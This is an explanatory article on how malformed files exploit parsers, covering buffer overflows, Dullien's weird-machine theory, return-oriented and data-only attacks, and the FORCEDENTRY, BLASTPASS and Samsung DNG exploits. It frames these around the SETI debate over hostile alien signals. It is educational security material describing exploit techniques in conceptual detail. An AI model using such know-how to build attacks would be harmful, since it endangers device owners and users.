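# Exploits triggered by parsing untrusted data, and whether alien signals could carry them

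## How decoding data can compromise a computer, and how the question reached SETI

Attackers have taken control of computers and phones with image, audio and document files that nobody ran as programs. Software on the device only had to decode them. Opening such a file should be safe, because it is data for a program to work on, not a set of instructions for the computer to carry out. The attacks relied on *exploits*, which are inputs crafted to make a program break its own security rules. FORCEDENTRY, which took over iPhones in 2021 through a file that arrived as a message, did not require victims to open anything. Security researchers call such an attack *zero-click* because software processes the incoming data automatically, with no action by the user.

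Since 2002, a few scientists and security specialists have argued over whether a signal from another civilization could carry an exploit. The likely recipients work in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and use ordinary computers to record and analyse what their telescopes pick up. The danger to those computers depends on what a machine does when it decodes data and on how much an attacker has to know beforehand.

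### How a picture can overwrite a program

A file is a row of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. A set of rules called the format, not the bytes themselves, determines which bytes give a picture's width and which give the colour of its first dot. A *parser*, or decoder, is software that reads a stream of bits according to a format and turns it into structured data, such as a picture or a sound. Many formats contain length fields, which are numbers that specify how many bytes the next item takes up. Whoever made the file chose those numbers, so a parser that uses them without checking depends on a stranger having set them correctly.

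Suppose an image format puts a caption at the very end of the file, with a length field just before it. A careless parser reads the length, 10, and reserves 10 bytes of memory, called a buffer, to hold the caption. It then copies everything from that point to the end of the file into the buffer. In a valid file, the caption is 10 bytes long and fits. A malicious file also has 10 in its length field, but 50 bytes follow. The parser copies all 50 because it never checks whether they fit. The first 10 fill the buffer, and the other 40 overwrite whatever the program had stored in the adjacent memory.

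| Memory addresses | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100–109 | empty buffer | caption bytes 1–10 |
| 110–117 | width and height of the picture | caption bytes 11–18 |
| 118–125 | return address | caption bytes 19–26 |
| 126–149 | other working data | caption bytes 27–50 |

This is a *buffer overflow*, the classic case of *memory corruption*, a fault that lets input change parts of a program's memory that the programmers never meant it to reach.

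The most important entry in the table is the return address. When a program calls a subroutine, such as the one that copies captions, it stores the address where it should resume afterwards. As the Canadian security specialist Marcus Leech explains in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, the dominant computer designs keep this address in the same region of memory, the stack, as the subroutine's own temporary data, and an overflowing buffer grows towards it. In the example, the processor finishes copying, reads the return address from addresses 118 to 125 and continues from that location. If those bytes are junk, the program crashes, which is the usual result of a malformed file. If the attacker has put the number 126 there, the processor goes to address 126 and runs the attacker's next 24 bytes as instructions, even though nobody ran the picture as a program.

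Twenty-four bytes is very little space, but real exploits can be short. Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), was 376 bytes long by Leech's count and spread through database servers in January 2003. Current systems usually prevent code from running in memory that holds data, so modern attackers tend to redirect the program to instructions it already contains. These attacks still often begin with a parser writing to memory it should not.

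The attacker in this example had to know that the gap between the buffer and the return address was exactly 8 bytes, and that the buffer began at address 100, so the attacker's code would sit at 126. The 24 bytes also had to be instructions for that particular make of processor, since another make would decode the same bytes as different instructions or as no valid instructions at all. An error in any of these details would most likely cause a crash instead of running the attacker's code. Leech notes that hackers on Earth learn such details by reading a program's source code or by taking apart the finished program.

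One common defence, *address randomization*, makes that knowledge harder to obtain by placing a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, which an attacker must then guess or compute. On the Linux systems that Leech looked at, the start of the stack moved over a range of roughly 8 million addresses, so the number 126 would be right only by luck. Another defence, a *sandbox*, limits what a program can reach if it is compromised, so an attacker who takes control of the picture viewer still cannot read the user's mail. To escape the sandbox, the attacker needs another fault and the knowledge to exploit it.

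### What it means to "run" a message

Discussions of hostile signals often turn on whether anyone would be foolish enough to run one. The word covers three quite different situations.

A recipient may execute a message on purpose. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, imagine a transmission presented as a galactic library in the form of an artificial intelligence, with directions for starting it up. A recipient may also merely decode a message, but with faulty software, as in the caption example. Even software without faults can run a sender's code if the message's format is itself a programming language. Hippke and Learned give the example of TeX, the typesetting system in which many scientists write their equations. TeX is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform, so a machine that lays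 out a page of TeX is carrying out the author's instructions. A sender who compresses a message to save transmission time also has to supply code for unpacking it, and nobody can work through billions of that code's steps by hand.

A programmable format lets the sender run computations on the receiving computer without first finding a bug. This is a considerable advantage, but it does not give the sender full control of the computer. A TeX document can do only what the TeX software permits, which may include looping forever or filling up the memory. To do more, it needs a fault in that software or a permission that someone granted too freely.

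Only deliberate execution requires someone to decide to trust the sender. With a faulty parser or a programmable format, the recipient may think they are only looking at the data. Some messages are simple enough to avoid the problem. The SETI Decrypt Challenge, a puzzle set by the astronomer René Heller, was a string of 1,902,341 bits that encoded black and white dots. Hippke and Learned point out that once the solver has understood this, they can do the rest on printed paper, and any harm would have to come from what the picture means.

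### Carrigan's warning

Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, raised the question with SETI researchers at a bioastronomy conference in 2002. He had touched on a similar idea in *The Siren Stars*, a story he wrote with Nancy Carrigan that ran in the magazine *Analog* in 1970. His conference paper, *The Ultimate Hacker* (Carrigan, 2004), compared the risk to biological contamination from space, which scientists recognize as a remote possibility, and argued that a signal might likewise contain harmful information and need decontaminating. According to SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), the precedent was the handling of the first moon rocks in 1969.

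Starting in 1999, SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, divided up recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico and sent the pieces to volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signals. Millions of machines took part. According to Sample (2005), in the *Guardian* report *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, Carrigan's main concern was that a signal could, by design or by accident, do widespread damage if SETI released it onto the internet unchecked. He wanted the network to have a quarantine that would trap such a signal first.

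Carrigan took the argument further in a paper for the International Astronautical Congress in Bremen in autumn 2003, estimating how much a hostile sender could transmit. He assumed a link of about 100 kilobits per second at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. Leech, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, assumed Arecibo-sized dishes at both ends and found no reasonable ground to dispute the capacity. The beam would be only 0.007 degrees wide, so each side would have to track the other very precisely. *Starry Messages* (Carrigan, 2010) cites an estimate from Darren Leigh's thesis that sending one word 4,000 light years between dishes 200 metres across might cost about a dollar in electricity.

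Carrigan's link ran at a hundred kilobits per second, a home broadband speed of the period, which is enough bandwidth to send a large and intricate program. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) lists some of the sizes he used for comparison: about 1 gigabyte for a desktop operating system, 0.05 gigabytes for the effective information in the human genome, and between 1 and 10 gigabytes for an education through graduate school. At that speed, the genome would take a little more than an hour to send, the operating system about 22 hours, and the 10-gigabyte education about nine days.

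Carrigan also thought that larger messages would be more dangerous. In David (2003), *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a Space.com report on the Bremen paper, he accepts that astronomers could handle a beacon of under a hundred kilobytes, repeating every ten seconds or so, without many precautions. He was troubled by the huge library that some SETI researchers hope to receive. Its senders would almost certainly compress it, so the message would have to include instructions for decompression, and it could easily be too big for anyone to work out its purpose before processing it. He compared the predicament to that of Odysseus, with wax in the programmers' ears and the chief astronomer strapped to the receiving tower.

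The version that drew the most attention was *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?*, published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006. Carrigan set out two scenarios in a passage that the computer scientist Martyn Amos quoted in *Little green hackers* (2005), before the paper was published. In one, a virus in the message takes over the receiving computer. In the other, a readable message supplies "impenetrable software code or instructions for a hardware translator", which the recipients need to handle a second, opaque message. Carrigan warned that in either case the damage may be done before anyone realizes an attack is under way, and there may be no chance to cut the power.

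The two scenarios require very different abilities of the sender. A virus must work on a machine the sender has never seen, whereas with the readable message, the recipients would build the machine or write the software themselves, to the sender's specification. Carrigan thought both were dangerous, but most of his critics addressed only the virus scenario.

### The firewall reply

When Carrigan first spoke, some people were already arguing, as he reported in 2004, that the "idiosyncratic computer logic and code constitute an impenetrable firewall". The argument is that computers on Earth are built on many arbitrary choices, from the size of a byte to the layout of the stack, and a sender who does not know those choices cannot write an exploit for them. Sample reports the computer scientists' version, that a computer on Earth would be as alien to the aliens as they would be to us. The argument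 was much the same in 2026, when Cooper and Ejaz, in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, compared the case to Windows viruses, which usually don't affect Macs.

The farther away a civilization is, the harder it would be for it to design an attack that works on our computers. The antivirus company F-Secure gave the example of a civilization 25 light years away that picked up old television broadcasts in 1980 and immediately decided to attack. Its signal would arrive in 2005 and have to work on the computers of that year, though its designers had seen nothing later than the television of 1955. In Carrigan's scenario, a civilization fifty light years away replied to Earth's first radio transmissions, so it would have to guess even further ahead.

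This is a strong reply to the virus scenario, and it agrees with the caption example, where the attack failed without exact facts about the target. But it concerns what the sender can know and doesn't show that decoding is safe. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student with Berkeley's SETI group, made this distinction in io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* He said that the group's software never executed or decoded its input, but that it did not check the input rigorously, and a sender with very deep knowledge of the programs and the hardware might be able to overflow a buffer. He added that anyone who knew that much would do better to attack satellite ground stations or mobile phones.

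The reply is even weaker against the readable message, as a commenter on Centauri Dreams noted in 2006. The commenter wrote that a virus must exploit particular weaknesses in a particular architecture, so if a signal worked as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it had not come from another star. A Trojan horse avoids this problem because the sender can describe a computer of any design and enclose the code for it.

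Press coverage of Carrigan's warning was mostly critical. In *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) called it "the most bizarre movie-plot threat to date", using his term for vivid, highly specific dangers that draw attention away from likelier ones. In *The Virus That Came From Outer Space*, a Help Net Security columnist was irritated by the warning, particularly because it came from a scientist. Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, calculated that a blind attack had essentially no chance of succeeding.

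In mocking the idea, Amos argued that a virus must be in a form the machine can execute, and that somebody would then have to run it knowingly. The first point is correct and is essentially the firewall reply, but the second is wrong. A buffer overflow runs its payload without anyone's knowledge, and attackers had been using overflows for years by 2005.

By 2010 Carrigan himself was reporting that many considered the conjecture deeply flawed. Hippke and Learned revived it in 2018. They concluded that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty, but they judged the risk very small and strongly encouraged people to read any message that arrives. Schneier (2018), in *Malware from Space*, thought humans were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs. Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics and is leading the revision of SETI's Declaration of Principles,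 told Cooper and Ejaz in January 2026 that the concern is legitimate. The draft revision calls for safe and resilient data handling and secure archives, but it has no rule specifically about the risk of a harmful message.

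## Why input can act as a program

In the caption example, the attack made the processor run the attacker's own 24 bytes as instructions. Many exploits add no instructions. Instead, the attacker chooses input that makes the program apply its own code to the wrong data. Hackers worked this way for years before anyone wrote down a theory of it. They called the unintended computer they were using a *weird machine*, a name that comes from a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* The most notable formal account came in December 2017 from the security researcher Thomas Dullien. His *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* defines both the weird machine and the exploit.

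### The machine the programmer wanted

Dullien observes that nobody can say what a bug is without saying what the program should have done. He therefore imagines an *intended finite-state machine*, which has no bugs by definition. A finite-state machine is a set of situations, called states, with rules that give the next state and any output for each possible input. A ticket barrier is a simple example, since a valid ticket unlocks it and a person walking through locks it again. Any real program also fits the description because a real computer has finite memory, although the number of states is usually enormous.

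The intended machine isn't available as hardware, so the programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose processor emulate it. At any moment, the processor and its memory are in one of three kinds of state. A *sane* state corresponds to a state of the intended machine. A *transitory* state lies on the way between two sane states, and the processor will reach the next sane state whatever input arrives. A *weird* state is any state that is neither sane nor transitory.

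A picture viewer that is copying a 10-byte caption into its 10-byte buffer is in a transitory state, and it is in a sane state once the copy is finished. If an eleventh byte overwrites the picture's width, the viewer enters a weird state, because the viewer the programmer intended never stores part of a caption as the width. Programming mistakes like this are probably the most common cause of weird states. Dullien also lists hardware faults that flip bits in memory, and errors that damage the program itself in storage or transmission.

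A program usually has no means of detecting that it has entered a weird state. It goes on applying code written for sane states, which mostly turns one weird state into another. Dullien calls the result a weird machine and writes it as a list of seven parts, the same seven that define any finite-state machine with output:

(Q_weird, q_init, Q_sane ∪ Q_trans, Σ′, Δ′, δ′, σ′)

Q_weird is the set of weird states, and q_init is the weird state where the attacker gets in. The third entry contains all the sane and transitory states, which are stopping points because the program resumes its normal work if it reaches one. Σ′ and Δ′ are the sets of possible inputs and outputs, δ′ determines the next state, and σ′ determines the output.

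The inputs serve as this machine's instructions. Nobody designed them for this, so they tend to be awkward and have many side effects. The attacker has to work out what each one does from the program's code and the weird state it starts in.

### Who is programming whom

To a programmer, the code is the program and the input is data. An attacker cannot change the code but can choose which requests to send and in what order. Different requests trigger different long series of processor instructions, and the attacker can treat each series as one large instruction. For the attacker, then, the requests are the program, and the contents of memory are the data it works on. Dullien argues that each side calls what it controls the program and the rest the data, and that neither description is mathematically preferable.

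Usually this makes no difference. A customer pressing buttons on a cash machine is programming it in this sense, but every sequence of buttons leads to a state that the bank intended. If the input can reach a weird state, the sender can do far more. The makers of FORCEDENTRY, for example, built a logic circuit out of an image decoder's drawing operations.

Dullien defines exploitation as three steps. The attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state, moves it from there into a weird state, and then programs the weird machine until it violates a *security property*, which is a statement about inputs and outputs that should hold for the intended machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that makes this statement false.

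### One flipped bit in a linked list

Dullien's example is a small server that stores secrets. Each request consists of two 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If the password is already stored, the server prints the secret stored with it and deletes the pair. The server has room for 5,000 pairs and prints 0 when something is wrong.

The security property is that nobody gets a secret without knowing or guessing its password. If a defender stores a random password-secret pair and an attacker sends n requests, the attacker's chance of obtaining the secret should be at most n/2³², or about one in 4.3 billion per request.

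Dullien wrote two versions of this server and gave the attacker an unrealistically strong power. The attacker may flip a single bit once, at any moment, anywhere in memory except the first seven cells, which represent the processor's registers.

The faster version uses linked lists. Each entry takes up three neighbouring memory cells, which hold a password, a secret and a *link* (the address of the next entry). To find a password, the server follows the links from entry to entry. A second list connects the free entries, and the server stores the address of the first free one separately.

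Dullien's diagrams number the memory cells from 0, starting after the protected registers. The attacker first deposits three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8. The defender's pair goes into cells 9 to 11. The attacker then withdraws two pairs and deposits two new ones in the freed space. These are all legitimate requests, and the server is still in a sane state. The link in cell 5 now contains 6, because the next entry starts at cell 6. The first free entry starts at cell 12.

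Now the attacker flips one bit. In binary, 6 is 110, and flipping the last digit gives 111, which is 7. A search that follows this link lands one cell too far, and the server reads the wrong three cells as an entry.

| Cell | What it holds | How the server reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | attacker's password | skipped |
| 7 | attacker's secret | password |
| 8 | link | secret |
| 9 | defender's password | link |

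The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password, which they know because they deposited it themselves as a secret. The server finds a match, prints the contents of cell 8 and deletes the false entry. To delete an entry, it adds the three cells to the free list by writing the address of the first free entry, 12, into the cell it treats as the link. Here that is cell 9, which holds the defender's password, so the password is now 12. An undamaged link still leads to the defender's entry, so when the attacker sends 12 as a password, the server prints the defender's secret.

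The program for this weird machine consists of two requests, each of which looks like an ordinary pair of numbers. Its first instruction, "delete this entry", actually writes 12 into cell 9. The attacker never learned the original password, but had to know how the server lays out an entry, the order in which it allocates cells and where the free space began.

### The same bit in a flat array

The slower version stores the pairs in a row of 10,000 cells, with two cells per pair and zeros in empty places. It searches the row from the beginning each time. It has no links, so no cell contains the address of another.

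Dullien proved that the same attacker gains almost nothing here. The proof goes through everything one flipped bit can do to the row. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), a talk on the same material, gives a shorter version of the list.

- The flip may change a stored password. If the pair is the attacker's, they could have withdrawn it and deposited it again under the altered password. If it is the defender's, the attacker doesn't know the new password any more than the old one.
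- It may change a stored secret. The attacker could have done this to their own pair with ordinary requests, and still needs the password to read the defender's.
- It may put a number into an empty place. If the number lands in the secret's cell, the server still treats the place as empty and later overwrites it. If it lands in the password's cell, the server will print 0 for that password and then return to a sane state. This is odd behaviour but gives nothing away.
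- It may leave two pairs with the same password. An attacker who can't flip bits can get the same output by using a spare password for one of them.

A bit flip can also turn a password or secret with only one bit set into zero, and ordinary requests can reproduce its effects too.

The number 10,000 is roughly the most requests an attacker would need to imitate the flip. The server always fills the first empty place, so putting a pair in a particular position can mean filling up to 4,999 earlier places with dummies and then clearing them, which takes 9,998 requests. Each request allows one guess at the password. The power to flip a bit therefore helps an attacker at most as much as about 10,000 guesses out of 4.3 billion, or one chance in 430,000.

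The proof assumes that the server is secure when nobody corrupts its memory, and it covers only one bit flip. The safe design is also slower, since a search may have to read all 5,000 pairs. Still, the proof establishes that some programs can survive memory corruption. Dullien distinguishes non-exploitability from correctness. A provably correct program has no software fault that leads to a weird state, but even a provably correct parser runs on hardware that may flip a bit. In a non-exploitable program, every weird state that a given attacker can reach is harmless.

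### Not every fault is exploitable

The theory does not imply that every parser is exploitable. Input cannot put a parser into a weird state if the parser has no fault, and the flat array shows that an attacker may gain nothing useful from a weird state. Whether a faulty parser is exploitable depends on what its weird machine can do, and there is no general method for finding out.

Dullien expects few programs to be safe from exploitation when attackers have enough time to prepare. He suspects that a linked list in the same memory as the flipped bit may be enough for an attack. He is judging from experience and has not proved this, but confident predictions of safety have a poor record. Dullien mentions faults in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips in memory chips. In each case, much of the security community was wrongly convinced that attackers could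 not exploit the fault.

*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, goes further by treating exploitability as a property of modern systems themselves. It describes programmer error as only one of many ways to reach the same weird machine. It gives the example of fast processors, which work ahead on instructions they may not need, a behavior researchers have turned into a general-purpose weird machine. Exploitability may well be inherent in a phone or a browser, but it is not inherent in Dullien's flat-array server, whose listing is 45 lines long.

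Because a weird machine arises from one particular program, an exploit for one image decoder will usually not work on another, even if both have the same type of bug. But different versions of the same program often produce similar weird machines. Dullien notes that attackers therefore specialize and build up libraries of tricks for a target they attack repeatedly.

### Keeping data and code apart

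Carrigan's critics argued that our computers would be unfamiliar to an alien. According to Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, programmers also pointed out that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, so a signal that arrives as data should remain data.

The attack on the linked lists works even though Dullien's imaginary processor keeps its instructions entirely separate from its data and the server follows only the paths its programmer wrote. Attackers have used the same kind of attack on real machines.

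Operating systems enforce the separation by marking each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. With this protection, the processor in the caption example would not run the 24 bytes at address 126. *Return-oriented programming* gets around the protection by using code already in executable memory. *Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, explains the method. A subroutine ends with a return instruction, which takes an address from the stack and sends the processor there. An attacker who can overwrite the stack can write a column of addresses, each leading to a short snippet of the program's own code that ends in a return. One snippet might load a number from memory, and another might add two numbers. When a snippet finishes, its return instruction picks up the next address in the column, so the attacker's data controls what the processor does.

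Roemer and colleagues found enough snippets in the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, to carry out any computation on two very different types of processor. Instructions on Intel's x86 vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can produce another that no programmer wrote, which adds to the supply of snippets. The reuse of existing code predates their work, going back at least to 1997. They acknowledge that on most systems a short chain of snippets is enough to switch off the memory protection, after which the attacker can run injected code as before. The full method therefore matters most on machines where the protection cannot be switched off.

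The AVC Advantage, an American voting machine designed in the early 1980s, keeps its software in read-only chips, and its circuits prevent it from running instructions stored in working memory. In *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues took it over with data on a memory cartridge. The data overflowed a buffer and then strung together snippets from just 16 kilobytes of the machine's built-in code and data. The attack could move any fraction of votes from one candidate to another, and it worked the first time they tried it on the real hardware.

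The attackers had no source code, but they had a voting machine from a lot of five that a computer scientist had bought as government surplus for $82. The work took a little under 16 person-months, and they estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000. Separating data from code did not prevent the attack, nor did it reduce what the attackers needed to know, since every address in the column had to be right. According to Roemer and colleagues, address randomization equally hinders attacks that inject code and attacks that reuse it, unless the attacker can guess the addresses, learn them from a leak, or succeed by overwriting only part of one.

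Another defence, *control-flow integrity*, checks that a program jumps only to places its programmers intended. *Data-only attacks* evade this check by changing the values the program uses to make decisions, without altering its jump targets. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which a buffer overflow changes a variable that records whether the user has logged in.

Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005) that real servers have the same weakness. One of the servers they attacked was an SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. Their attack set the server's "authenticated" flag while it was reading a packet, so the server let them in even after rejecting their password. For this demonstration, they had to turn off a checksum test that would otherwise have discarded the packet.

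Their attack on a file server needed no such help. The server briefly ran certain operations with the system administrator's powers, then switched back to the user's identity by looking up a stored number. Chen and colleagues changed that number to 0, which stands for the administrator, so the server kept those powers. They could then download the system's list of accounts, add an administrator and upload it again. These attacks did as much harm as conventional exploits of the same bugs but required more knowledge of the target, which Chen and colleagues got by reading the source code.

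Data-only attacks can also perform long computations. *Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues) illustrates this with a server that handles messages in a loop, where an overflow lets each message reset the server's working variables. One line in the loop adds two numbers, and another copies a number. By choosing the numbers and addresses those lines work on, a sender can make each message carry out one step of a computation. Hu and colleagues searched nine real programs and found 7,518 such usable fragments. Eight of the nine had fragments that could simulate arbitrary computation, though the researchers confirmed that they could assemble a complete attack of that power in only two. One of their working exploits probed its target more than 700 times, so it depended on a live connection.

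Building such attacks once took a lot of manual work, but *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) describes a later tool that builds them automatically, given a program with a suitable fault and a description of what the attacker wants. Many defences slow programs down too much or don't work with existing software. One system for full memory safety increases running time by 116 per cent on average.

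The ability to compute anything is a poor measure of danger. Dullien objects to papers that use it as one, because a program can offer its users unlimited computation without violating any security property. An attack can also succeed without that ability, as the SSH attack did when it gave a stranger administrator access without computing anything.

### Formats that no checker can judge

Some researchers have looked for the source of parser bugs in the formats themselves, using the mathematics of formal languages. This approach is called *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols, and a *recognizer* is a machine that decides whether a given string belongs to the set. Every parser contains a recognizer, even if its programmers never thought of it as one, because some files are valid and others are not. According to the LangSec synopsis published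 at Dartmouth, weird machines are likely wherever programmers leave the set of valid inputs vague and scatter the checks through the rest of the code. The caption parser, for example, starts copying before any code has checked that the caption is as long as the file declares.

Languages form a hierarchy, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, according to how powerful a machine it takes to recognize them.

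| Language | Recognizer it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | finite-state machine | digits followed by a full stop |
| Context-free | finite-state machine with a stack | correctly nested brackets |
| Context-sensitive | computer with memory in proportion to the input | a number followed by exactly that many items |
| Recursively enumerable | computer with unlimited memory | programs that eventually stop |

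If the recognizer is too weak for its language, some inputs will put it into states nobody planned for. The synopsis advises designers to use only regular or context-free formats, whose recognizers are the easiest to generate automatically and get right. This advice is stricter than necessary, because a length field with no upper limit takes a format beyond the context-free languages, yet a careful parser can check the field with a single comparison.

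The last row of the table covers formats that are full programming languages, such as TeX. Even a carefully written checker can't predict, for every document in such a format, what laying it out will lead to. This follows from the *halting problem*. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any program would ever stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. Similar arguments apply to most other questions about what a program will do.

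It is mathematically impossible for a checker to let through all the safe documents and none of the dangerous ones. But a receiver willing to lose some harmless files can use a cautious checker that rejects everything it cannot clear, and a computer can stop any document that runs for more than a minute. For such a receiver, the synopsis is too pessimistic when it concludes that "There is no 80/20 engineering solution to the Halting Problem."

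A difficulty also arises when two programs read the same file, such as a scanner that inspects it and a viewer that opens it afterwards. The inspection is worth little if the viewer reads the file differently. For regular languages, and for context-free languages simple enough to read without ambiguity, a general procedure can determine whether two recognizers accept exactly the same inputs. No such procedure exists for more complex languages, and testing can find disagreements between the scanner and the viewer but can't rule them out.

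## Image and audio files that took over phones

FORCEDENTRY, a 2021 iPhone exploit, began with two pieces of software that read the same file differently. One treated it as a GIF because its name ended in .gif, while the other identified the format from the contents and decoded it as a PDF. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments, built the exploit to install its Pegasus spyware. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured a sample aimed at a Saudi activist and passed it to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws. Beer and Groß analysed it there and called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen.

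### FORCEDENTRY: a PDF posing as a GIF

The attackers needed only the victim's phone number or Apple username, because the file arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service. In 2016, NSO's targets received text messages with a link, and the attack failed if they didn't tap it. The 2021 file compromised the phone before anything appeared on the screen.

Apple wanted animated GIFs sent in messages to loop endlessly. A GIF contains a number for how often it should loop, so Apple could have just copied the file and changed that number, which Beer and Groß think was probably the intention. But the function that Apple's programmers called decoded the picture and drew it again as a new GIF. It used ImageIO, Apple's image library, which works out a file's format from its contents and ignores the file extension. Any file named .gif could therefore reach more than 20 decoders, some of them for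 obscure and complicated formats, with probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code between them. The decoding happened outside BlastDoor, the sandbox Apple had built for incoming messages.

The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scanned pages. A JBIG2 encoder saves space by storing one copy of shapes that resemble each other. If the letter e appears 300 times on a page, the file can store one e and 300 positions, and the decoder draws that e at each position. Since the copies don't match the originals exactly, the file can also store corrections, which the decoder combines with the pixels already on the page using the logical operations AND, OR, XOR or XNOR. A JBIG2 file is in effect a list of drawing commands that the decoder carries out once, in order.

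One of these commands draws text with shapes from several collections that appeared earlier in the file. The decoder adds up the sizes of the collections, uses the total to reserve memory for the shapes' addresses, then writes the addresses there. It keeps the total in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. Beyond that, the total starts again from zero, which is called an *integer overflow*. If the true total were 4,294,967,300, for example, the decoder would get 4 and reserve room for only four addresses.

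The decoder would then have written more than 32 gigabytes of addresses past the end of its buffer and crashed. To prevent this, the attackers arranged memory so that the decoder's list of collections lay just beyond the buffer. The first addresses written past the buffer replaced entries in that list. When the decoder looked up the next collection, it found a single picture instead. It copies shapes only from collections, so it stopped writing.

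Three more addresses had meanwhile landed in the record that describes the current page, with half of one in the field for the page's height. The attackers couldn't predict the new height, but it was certain to be very large. The decoder uses the height to check whether a drawing command stays on the page, so later commands could draw far outside it, over other parts of the program's memory. The attackers could also draw new values into the page's own record to choose where the next commands would write.

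The attackers could now change any memory if they knew its distance from the page, but address randomization still hid the distances to the places they needed to change. Attackers who break into a web browser usually solve this problem with JavaScript, which can search memory and calculate the distances. A JBIG2 file can't include scripts, and the decoder reads the file only once.

The attackers built the missing computer out of drawing commands. If a correction covers just one pixel, it combines two bits and stores the result, as a logic gate in a processor does. Two of the four operations are enough to add one bit to another:

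| First bit | Second bit | XOR gives the digit | AND gives the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the sum 1 + 1, which is 10 in binary. Adding longer numbers takes a chain of these steps, each passing its carry to the next. An AND followed by an XOR with 1 makes a NAND gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. The attackers used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. It searched the phone's memory and calculated addresses, and the code for escaping the process's sandbox started running on it.

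This is a weird machine in Dullien's sense, and it ran during a single pass of the decoder over one file. The attackers did not need to know the phone's memory layout in advance, because the circuit computed it on the phone. They also did not need any reply from the phone during the attack.

The attackers still had to know a lot about the phone, including how iOS places buffers of different sizes, how the decoder arranges the fields of a page record, and roughly which range of addresses the phone uses. Some of this was easy to get, since Apple had taken its JBIG2 decoder from Xpdf, an open-source PDF viewer. Apple fixed the overflow on 13 September 2021 and moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor a week later, with iOS 15.

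### BLASTPASS: an attacker who knew the layout

Two years later, Citizen Lab caught another NSO exploit that reached iPhones through images in a message, and named it BLASTPASS. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer describes looking for another circuit made of image operations and finding none.

The message carried a pass for Apple's Wallet app. The pass contained two images with names ending in .png, but one was a WebP file and the other a TIFF. A flaw in the WebP decoder let the attackers write one 32-bit number a fixed distance past the end of a buffer. They had almost no control over the number, and the decoder detected the error immediately afterwards and stopped reading.

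The attackers made up for this by arranging the phone's memory in advance. The WebP file was 5.5 megabytes, nearly all of it in a metadata field meant for camera manufacturers. Parsing that field made the phone reserve memory almost half a million times, which produced the arrangement they wanted. The stray number then landed in the records of the allocator, the software that hands out memory, and changed the recorded size of one piece from 3 blocks to 39. Once the phone had released this oversized piece, it reused the space for data from the TIFF, which overwrote part of an address still in use. The altered address led to a fake object that the attackers had placed in memory.

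The fake object was full of complete addresses, all correct for the targeted phone. Beer concluded that when the attackers built the pass, they already knew the phone's model, its exact version of iOS and where address randomization had put the target program's memory. They probably learned the memory location from a separate exploit against HomeKit, Apple's smart-home software, though this is a working theory based on unusual HomeKit traffic in related cases.

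An attacker with this information doesn't need to build a computer inside an image, but getting it requires feedback from the phone. After taking control, BLASTPASS also needed another message containing the key to decrypt its next stage. The attack was so narrowly tailored that Beer could reproduce most of it only with a borrowed iPhone running iOS 16.6, the same version as the victim's.

### Samsung: a one-pixel picture with thousands of commands

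Between July 2024 and February 2025, six suspicious pictures appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people can have files checked for malware. Their names suggested that several had arrived over WhatsApp. Google Project Zero found that they were exploits for Samsung phones. They had the file extensions of ordinary JPEG photos but were in Digital Negative (DNG) format, which Adobe created for unprocessed camera data.

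Samsung phones have a service that supports AI features in other apps. It periodically scans the owner's photos and videos, including those saved by WhatsApp, and decodes them with a library made by Quramsoft. WhatsApp is not supposed to download pictures from strangers automatically, so a victim may have had to tap the picture once to download it. Project Zero has no evidence that the attackers could avoid this step. Once the picture was downloaded, the attack did not require anyone to open it.

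DNG files contain commands by design. The format lets a camera leave some of the processing, such as correcting lens distortion, to the software that opens the picture. The file lists these steps as *opcodes*, each with a number that identifies the operation, followed by its settings. There are three lists, one for each stage of decoding. The specification defines 14 operations, and a normal photo uses a handful of opcodes. The file that Project Zero analysed most closely held a picture of one pixel by one, but its third list had 5,347 opcodes.

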